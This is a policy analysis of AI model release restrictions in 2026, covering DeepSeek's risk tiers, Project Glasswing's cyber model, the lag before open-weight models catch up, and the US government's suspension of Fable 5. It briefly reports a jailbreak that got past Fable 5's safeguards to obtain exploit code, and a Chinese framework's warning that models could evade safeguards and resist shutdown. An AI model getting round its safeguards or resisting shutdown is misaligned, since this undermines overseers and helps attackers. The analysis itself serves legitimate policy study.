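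Outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict any of this is. The proof of a safety margin is an internal document, and the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still in its early stages, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The same article cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, which found that only 3.6 per cent, about 31 models, came with published safety results. DeepSeek had done some earlier testing that it kept private. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025 that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks internally.

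The policy is still a notable change for DeepSeek. The Russian newspaper article *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (AiF) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company would open even its most powerful models. DeepSeek says it doesn't consider openness itself a risk, and it hasn't announced that it will keep any particular model closed. But developers elsewhere who justify a release by predicting that DeepSeek will soon publish an equivalent model can now be a little less sure of that prediction.

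DeepSeek was also following a change in official Chinese thinking. In September 2025, an influential standards committee called TC260 issued the second version of its AI safety framework, with contributions from experts at Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this version as partly a response to the worldwide spread of open models, and suggests that, although it isn't binding, it might preview future standards. A third version, issued in September 2026, warned that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist being shut down.

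Alibaba and Tencent have tried another approach, releasing advanced models with weaker cyberattack abilities. This could reduce the danger while keeping the weights open, although users may be able to restore some of those abilities with further training.

### How the same model comes to need less approval

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other developers' models, so a model can change tier without changing itself. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 65 on a test of cyberattack skills, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. The new model is in L2, so DeepSeek has to analyse the red lines, test the model without guardrails and get approval before publishing the weights. A week later, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model is now in L1 and needs none of these extra steps, even though DeepSeek has learned nothing new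 about it.

The same thing can happen to stronger models as the best open and closed scores rise:

| Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Model scoring 65 | Model scoring 75 | Model scoring 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | L2 | L2 | L3 |
| 70 | 90 | L1 | L2 | L2 |
| 80 | 100 | L1 | L1 | L2 |
| 90 | 110 | L1 | L1 | L1 |

The loosening is understandable, because once attackers can download a model that scores 70, another that scores 65 probably gives them little extra help. Keeping the weaker model closed would mainly hurt customers and researchers who had a good use for it.

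But the rule loosens by the same amount whether the competitor tested its model for a year or not at all. If one developer publishes a model without careful testing, every developer with a lower-scoring model can skip careful testing too. The rule also won't tighten again, because nobody can recall published weights, so the best open-weight score stands even if the model that set it turns out to be very harmful.

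DeepSeek's red lines limit the damage as long as a model stays in L2 or L3. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is a score of 80. In the first three rows of the table, a model scoring 85 must still undergo an analysis that should reveal the problem. In the last row, the model is in L1, and ITHome's summary mentions no such analysis for that tier. A single competitor can therefore remove this check by publishing a model that scores 90. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring red-line analysis in every tier, at least for models above a certain score.

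DeepSeek might also loosen the rule for itself. If its own published models count as the open-weight reference, each model it publishes raises the threshold for L2. It could then advance in small steps, each with a small marginal risk. The committee would still have to approve every step that set a new record. A strict committee could stop this process, but one that looked only at the latest step might not.

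Measurement errors make the tiers even less reliable. On Epoch AI's index, the uncertainty ranges for leading models are more than ten points wide. If tests of cyberattack skills are nearly as imprecise, nobody can say with confidence that a model scoring 65 is better than one scoring 60. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could also choose a test on which its model came second.

This kind of rule gives an advantage to developers that release second. The first developer to publish a model at a new level of capability has to do the analysis and get approval, while a developer with a slightly weaker model can follow without doing either. If every developer had such a rule, some might wait for another to go first, which would slow the race a little. A developer with no rule has no reason to wait, and its model would probably become the reference for the others.

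### Whether fixed limits would do better

With a fixed limit, the model scoring 65 would need the same approval before and after the competitor's release. METR's template sets several fixed limits. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing it to outsiders, the developer has to verify the identity of users who want its advanced cyber functions. A model reaches the chemical and biological tier if its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The developer may not publish the weights of such a model, regardless of what others have published.

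A comparison with other models can also be a fixed limit if those models stay the same. METR presumes that a model belongs in the chemical and biological tier if it performs about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three models from 2025. A competitor's launch can't overturn this presumption, though better evidence, such as a laboratory study, can. In China, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) similarly judged models against "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning in seven areas, including cyberattacks and strategic deception.

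Fixed limits have a drawback when a rival has already released a model above them. If anyone can download 20 open-weight models that are above the limit, keeping a twenty-first closed gives almost no protection and deprives users of what may be a safer alternative. Limits can also become too strict or too loose over time. A score that was alarming in 2025 may matter less after software companies have repaired the flaws a model could exploit, or more if criminals have found better ways to use the model.

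Developers may not keep to a fixed limit. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in a year of fierce competition, and its old policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. An unconditional promise may be worth less than a conditional one if everyone expects the developer to abandon it under pressure.

A compromise would be to fix the limit and allow exceptions only on strong evidence. A developer wanting to publish a model above the limit would have to show that attackers can already get an equivalent one at a similar cost, with safeguards that are no harder to remove. It would also have to measure the added danger against a baseline with a fixed date. If the baseline is a score of 60, a model scoring 90 is 30 points above it, however many models have appeared in between. OpenAI's four conditions are a step in this direction,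 but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

A limit that applied to every developer would undermine the argument, since no rival could lawfully release first. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, and wanted the discussions to cover both open and closed models. If the limit left out open models, one developer free to publish its weights would be enough to make the argument true again.

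## How long a restriction lasts, and how open weights end it

Restricting a model protects people only until an equally capable model is available without the restriction. During this *protected period*, which starts when the restricted model launches, approved users can repair software with a tool that most attackers don't have.

A restriction ends at different times for different people. If a rival sells an equivalent model behind filters, the restriction ends only for attackers who can get past them. It also ends for anyone who steals the weights or borrows an approved user's password. When a developer publishes equivalent weights, it ends for anyone who can rent the hardware to run them, and nobody can restore it.

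### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

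Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws and stage test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to open-source security groups.

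In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

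This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it leaves out almost everyone. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. A small hospital outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody is using Mythos Preview to check the booking system that the hospital's staff wrote.

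Anthropic later widened access in other ways. In August, it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor model. They received its findings but couldn't use the model directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains. Since October, security professionals on paid plans have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which covers the newer Mythos 5.1.

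OpenAI gave more people access from the start. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It planned to offer the model to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. People could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, according to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so they could sign up (Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026)).

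A larger programme helps more defenders, but attackers are harder to keep out. If one approved applicant in 2,000 is an impostor, the chance of including at least one is about 2.5 per cent in a programme with 50 members and 92 per cent in one with 5,000.

### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies employ people to maintain and fix their own code.

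Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which tracks flaws found by any Claude model.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
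| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had thus fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. But VulnCheck counted only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and maintainers have not received reports on most of the 37,966 findings. VulnCheck also interpreted a rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

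VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. Anthropic now offers a scanner that leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and have yet to assess nine. The model's severity ratings are also unreliable. Help Net Security compared its ratings for 27 flaws with those of independent scorers and maintainers, and found that 13 were too high and that only one of its eight "critical" ratings was supported.

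Repairing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that security messages to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Several industry groups have since started projects to speed up repairs.

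It's also unclear how much capability the restriction kept from attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers could already find the same flaws with models on sale, so the restriction did not keep that ability from them. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

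The evidence for a leap in the ability to exploit flaws is stronger. Starting from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. Anthropic designed and ran this test, with some of the browser's defences removed, and nobody has independently replicated it. The restriction therefore probably did more to hold back exploits than to keep flaws secret. VulnCheck knows of real attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, though this could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that few attackers wanted them.

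### How soon other models catch up

A rival came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack step by step. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second by May. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5's result as part of a wider trend. The two models weren't necessarily equal, because Mythos Preview went on to complete both of UK AISI's ranges and Digital Watch credits GPT-5.5 with only one. The ranges also don't measure how much help a criminal could get from a model despite its filters.

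A model's *capability lag* is the time until another developer, or an open-weight model, matches it. Open-weight models take longer than closed ones to catch up. Estimates of the lag depend on which abilities the researchers measure.

| Measure | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber range | First and second closed models to complete a simulated attack | Weeks |
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | Best open and closed models on many kinds of task | 4 months on average |
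| UK AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag of open models hasn't changed much. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, or 7 points on its index, and later at four months, or 8 points. UK AISI found that open models were catching up on cyber tasks, where its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newer result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is at the upper end of that range, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organizations used different tests and models.

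Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight. But private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model perform worse.

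If the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Evidence up to mid-October suggests a date late in that range or after it. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3, the top-scoring open model on Epoch's cyber index in October, came out in August. If Epoch counted the lag back from that release, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

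Rivals should take longer than the average lag to match an unusually large advance. If a model is two months ahead of the general trend, matching it should take about two months longer than average. Restricting the model may lengthen the wait further, because rivals without access can't train on its answers. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

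### What the extra months are worth

The value of a protected period depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose they know about a fixed set of flaws and repair half of the remaining ones every two months. After four months, 25 per cent of the flaws are left, and after seven months about 9 per cent. In general, the share left after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the time it takes to repair half of them.

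| Time to repair half the flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Benefit of the extra 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 16 points |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 18 points |
| 21 months | 88% | 79% | 8 points |

A longer delay helps little if defenders have already repaired nearly everything or are repairing hardly anything. The extra three months help most when repairs take a few months.

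The last row is close to the rate in Anthropic's open-source figures. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers fixed 532 flaws, or about 100 a month, while the backlog of reported but unfixed flaws grew from about 1,500 to 4,460. They fixed about 3.3 per cent of the average backlog each month, and at that rate it would take about 21 months to repair half of any given set of flaws. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for dangerous flaws. Some of the reports are false alarms or minor problems that maintainers may never fix, Anthropic doesn't know about every repair, and the serious bugs it tracked took two weeks on average to patch. Companies that fix their own code can also move much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a publicly available model.

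Repairs also help only once people install them. If installation takes a month, a seven-month delay gives defenders six useful months. With a two-month repair time, 12.5 per cent of the flaws then remain open to attack instead of 9 per cent.

A restricted programme may not reach all vulnerable software either. Suppose half of the flaws are in software whose owners have no access to the model and can't find them without it. Even if the approved users repair half of the remaining flaws in their own software every two months, 62.5 per cent of all flaws remain after four months and 54 per cent after seven. Admitting the other owners would then do far more good than extending the delay from four months to seven.

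Defenders who judge their safety by the share of flaws left may also feel safer than they are, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a system starts with ten flaws and each has a 9 per cent chance of surviving seven months, the chance that at least one survives is about 60 per cent, down from 94 per cent after four months. A delay can therefore remove most flaws and still leave most systems open to a determined attacker, although it makes attacks harder to find and repeat.

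### Why trailing developers give their weights away

A trailing developer will often be the one that ends a protected period. Suppose the leader earns 100 million dollars a month from hosted access and a trailing developer earns 2 million. If the trailing developer publishes the weights of a nearly equal model and this pushes prices down by 30 per cent, the leader loses 30 million a month, while the trailing developer loses at most the 2 million it was earning.

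A developer may gain much from releasing its weights openly. Yoon, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, argued in early 2025 that openness let Chinese companies draw on developers around the world, who improved the models without the companies paying for all the work. Companies that build products around a family of models are also likely to try its next version first, so free weights can turn a little-known model into a standard. And if a free model is good enough, leading developers find it hard to charge for exclusive access to theirs.

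These benefits shrink as a developer catches up. Once it earns 100 million dollars a month from its own service, it loses as much by publishing its best weights as the leader would. Yoon expected that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent might eventually restrict access to protect their revenue and intellectual property.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in late 2026 Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without downloadable weights and with weaker offensive cyber abilities. The reason might have been safety, revenue, or the draft export restrictions that China's commerce ministry had published on 16 October, and we can't tell which from the release alone.

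Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent had reduced the model's abilities during training by leaving out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, though the training data did cover finding and repairing flaws. Tencent's own specialists found no sign of a higher risk that Hy4 would help people break into software. Moonshot AI had limited the offensive abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

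Leaving knowledge out of an open-weight model should work better than training the model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing ability has to supply the data and train it in. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

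But the data filter may remove less hacking ability than it seems to. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill in coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to leave out. When a model finds a flaw and explains how to repair it, an attacker can use that explanation to locate the flaw. Once Hy4's weights are out, independent testers could measure how much hacking ability remains by retraining it on hacking material, but by then Tencent couldn't withdraw the model.

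### One mistaken publisher is enough

Open weights can end a protected period even if nobody wants to undercut a rival. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, it happens if the most optimistic of them thinks it would do good. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even if every member cares only about the common good.

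Suppose eight developers have comparable models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe, in which case it publishes. The chance that all eight judge correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 57 per cent. With two developers, it would be 19 per cent.

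This calculation assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research, run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. If they always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent however many there were. More realistically, some models are harder to judge than others. If each developer's chance of error is 2 per cent for half of the models and 18 per cent for the rest, the average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one developer publishes is 47 per cent. In this example, shared difficulties reduce the problem but do not come close to removing it.

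Differences between developers can raise the chance that at least one publishes in error. If seven developers each have a 5 per cent chance of error and the eighth has a 45 per cent chance, the average is again 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one publication rises to 62 per cent. Extra caution by the seven can't bring it below 45 per cent.

A developer can reduce its own error by asking what other developers concluded. Suppose it first thinks publication is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each developer's judgement is right 90 per cent of the time. Its own tests suggest that publication is safe, so it puts the chance of that at 90 per cent. If it then learns that two others independently judged publication unsafe, it should lower this to 10 per cent. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models closed is much weaker evidence than their actual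 judgements would be, because they would have a commercial reason to do that even if publication were safe.

The curse also works in reverse when all developers must agree before any of them can publish. If publication would do good, and each of eight developers had a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly refusing, publication would be blocked 57 per cent of the time.

### The case for publishing anyway

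The best argument for open weights is that they reach defenders whom a restricted programme leaves out. A company can run a downloaded model on confidential code without sending it to anyone, and doesn't have to persuade Anthropic or OpenAI that it is important enough to be given access. Legitimate users of public models can also run into restrictions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it told Axios that its cautious safeguards might route some genuine security work away from the model. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, recent open models are also much cheaper to run than the closed models they match, which matters to a charity or a small city with no security budget.

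Attackers get the same savings. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson). UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits.

Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether defenders lack a strong model or lack the time to fix flaws. A company that has programmers but no access to a strong model can fix more flaws once it gets one. An open-source project that gets 70 reports a month and has only a few volunteers gains little from another model that finds the same flaws, but an attacker can use that model to turn an unfixed flaw into an exploit. Publishing the weights of a model with Mythos Preview's abilities is therefore more dangerous now than it would be if repairs kept up with discoveries. It would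 become less dangerous if models got better at writing patches that maintainers could trust.

Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders check developers' claims. Researchers without Anthropic's approval can't repeat the Firefox test, and Schneier complains that the company asks the public to trust it without releasing the details. With an open-weight model, any group that can afford the hardware can repeat a test, look for hidden faults or study how the safeguards fail. Governments can test a model without open weights, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview while it was restricted, but independent researchers often can't.

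A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can create a short protected period first. Z.ai did something close to this when it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August. Two months' warning would let defenders fix half of the flaws they had heard about if the repair time were two months, but only about 6 per cent if it were 21 months.

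## Government control of releases in the United States

In 2026, the US government began to influence when and to whom American developers released their strongest models. Its methods differ mainly in what a developer risks by refusing.

In *testing by agreement*, a developer lets officials examine a model but can still release it whatever they find. In a *request*, officials ask the developer to delay or limit a release, and the developer can legally refuse. An *order* legally requires the developer to stop offering the model. Once an order is in force, officials can set a *condition for lifting the ban*, which the developer must meet before offering the model again.

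| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | The White House opposes wider access to Claude Mythos Preview | Request |
| 5 May | CAISI announces three more testing agreements | Testing by agreement |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary previews | Testing by agreement |
| 12 June | A directive bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order |
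| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Condition for lifting a ban |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | Request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the directive | Condition for lifting a ban |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 publicly, with the administration's approval | End of a request |
| 30 September | Google announces early government access to Gemini 4 Argon | Testing by agreement |

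### Objections and agreements in spring

The administration at first sought wider access to Mythos Preview for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Dario Amodei met officials at the White House on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced the model.

Less than two weeks later, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited concerns about security and computing capacity. The concern about capacity may have been partly self-interest, since a government that uses the model shares Anthropic's machines with every other customer. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos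 model access* (2026) adds that the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations damaged by Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its software unconditionally.

The programme soon grew despite the objection, and about 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

CAISI, the government's testing centre for AI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or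 none, so that testers can measure what a model would do for someone who bypassed them.

The agreements give officials no veto over releases, but the government can still restrict models from developers that sign them. Anthropic worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the government still restricted the model three days after launch.

### The executive order of 2 June

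*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was ready to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May, but postponed it after the White House had already invited leading AI executives. He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Roll Call (2026), which also reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

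He signed a very similar order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also gives the Secretary of Commerce a part in the consultations.

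The procedure, as set out in the Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works like this:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic spying, decides. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
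3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. A model that spends 30 days with the government and another 30 with partners reaches the public after two months. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model wouldn't be covered for being unusually good at designing pathogens.

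Developers take part voluntarily, and a clause in the section on frontier models states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But that clause applies only to its own section, and another provision preserves the existing legal powers of government departments. Ten days later, the government used its export control powers to impose a mandatory control on release that the order had not authorised.

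Keeping the test and its threshold secret has some advantages. Foreign governments could learn from a published test which hacking abilities worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check that officials treat similar models the same way.

The NSA also has a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An agency that breaks into foreign computers benefits from having a strong hacking model a month before defenders do, whether or not it needs that month for safety tests.

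### Why an export control switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

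An export-control directive limits who may receive a technology by nationality or location, and an online service cannot easily verify either. An internet address roughly indicates where a user is but does not show nationality, so it cannot distinguish a French engineer working in Boston from an American colleague. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for all users, including Americans.

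Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards (*jailbreaking*). The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*, the directive followed conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon competes with Anthropic, which could give it an interest in stopping a launch, but it is also a Glasswing partner and sells Claude through its cloud service.

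The suspension also frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries, some of whom asked for refunds (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use their AI systems.

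### The case for the suspension and Anthropic's reply

The best argument for the suspension starts from Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so only its safeguards kept the public from using them. When officials learned that somebody had bypassed those safeguards, they couldn't immediately know how much more of those abilities the method could unlock.

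If missing a serious jailbreak does 20 times as much harm as suspending a model needlessly, it is worth suspending the model when the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above about 5 per cent. This justifies acting quickly on thin evidence, but it justifies a long suspension only if the chance is still above that threshold after testers have examined the jailbreak.

The scope of the directive is harder to defend. It didn't bar Americans, though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block. A ban by nationality makes more sense if the worry is that foreign rivals will get a powerful model, and Chatham House lists anxiety about Chinese access among the motives behind American policy. Officials may also have chosen export controls because no other legal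 power would have worked as fast.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak hadn't revealed anything dangerous. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, this jailbreak added almost no risk.

Anthropic also explained why the jailbreak had been possible. Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and argues that Amazon's method bypassed only some of them and produced nothing harmful. The company had an interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, but others could repeat them with the same prompts. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's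 researchers, who tested both the old and the new safeguards, found them extremely strong.

Anthropic also objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It thinks no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If testers had a 5 per cent chance each week of finding a narrow jailbreak in a given model, and the government suspended every model in which they found one, a model's chance of lasting half a year would be 0.95²⁶, or about 26 per cent. Of ten models launched on the same day, about two or three would still be on sale by then, and developers would have to keep repairing and relaunching the rest.

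But the government never announced such a standard. It may have meant to apply it only to the most dangerous model, which would be reasonable if that model could do things that no other model could. According to Anthropic's evidence, however, the jailbreak didn't give access to any of those abilities. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a minor weakness in the safeguards is good evidence of a more serious one, and neither side has published data on how often it is.

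### What Anthropic did to get its models back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company's work with the government had brought "significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American, according to Chatham House. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place even though that version has more safeguards, probably because a few known organisations are easier to trust than the general public.

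The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after the directive. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that officials had told Anthropic they would end the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

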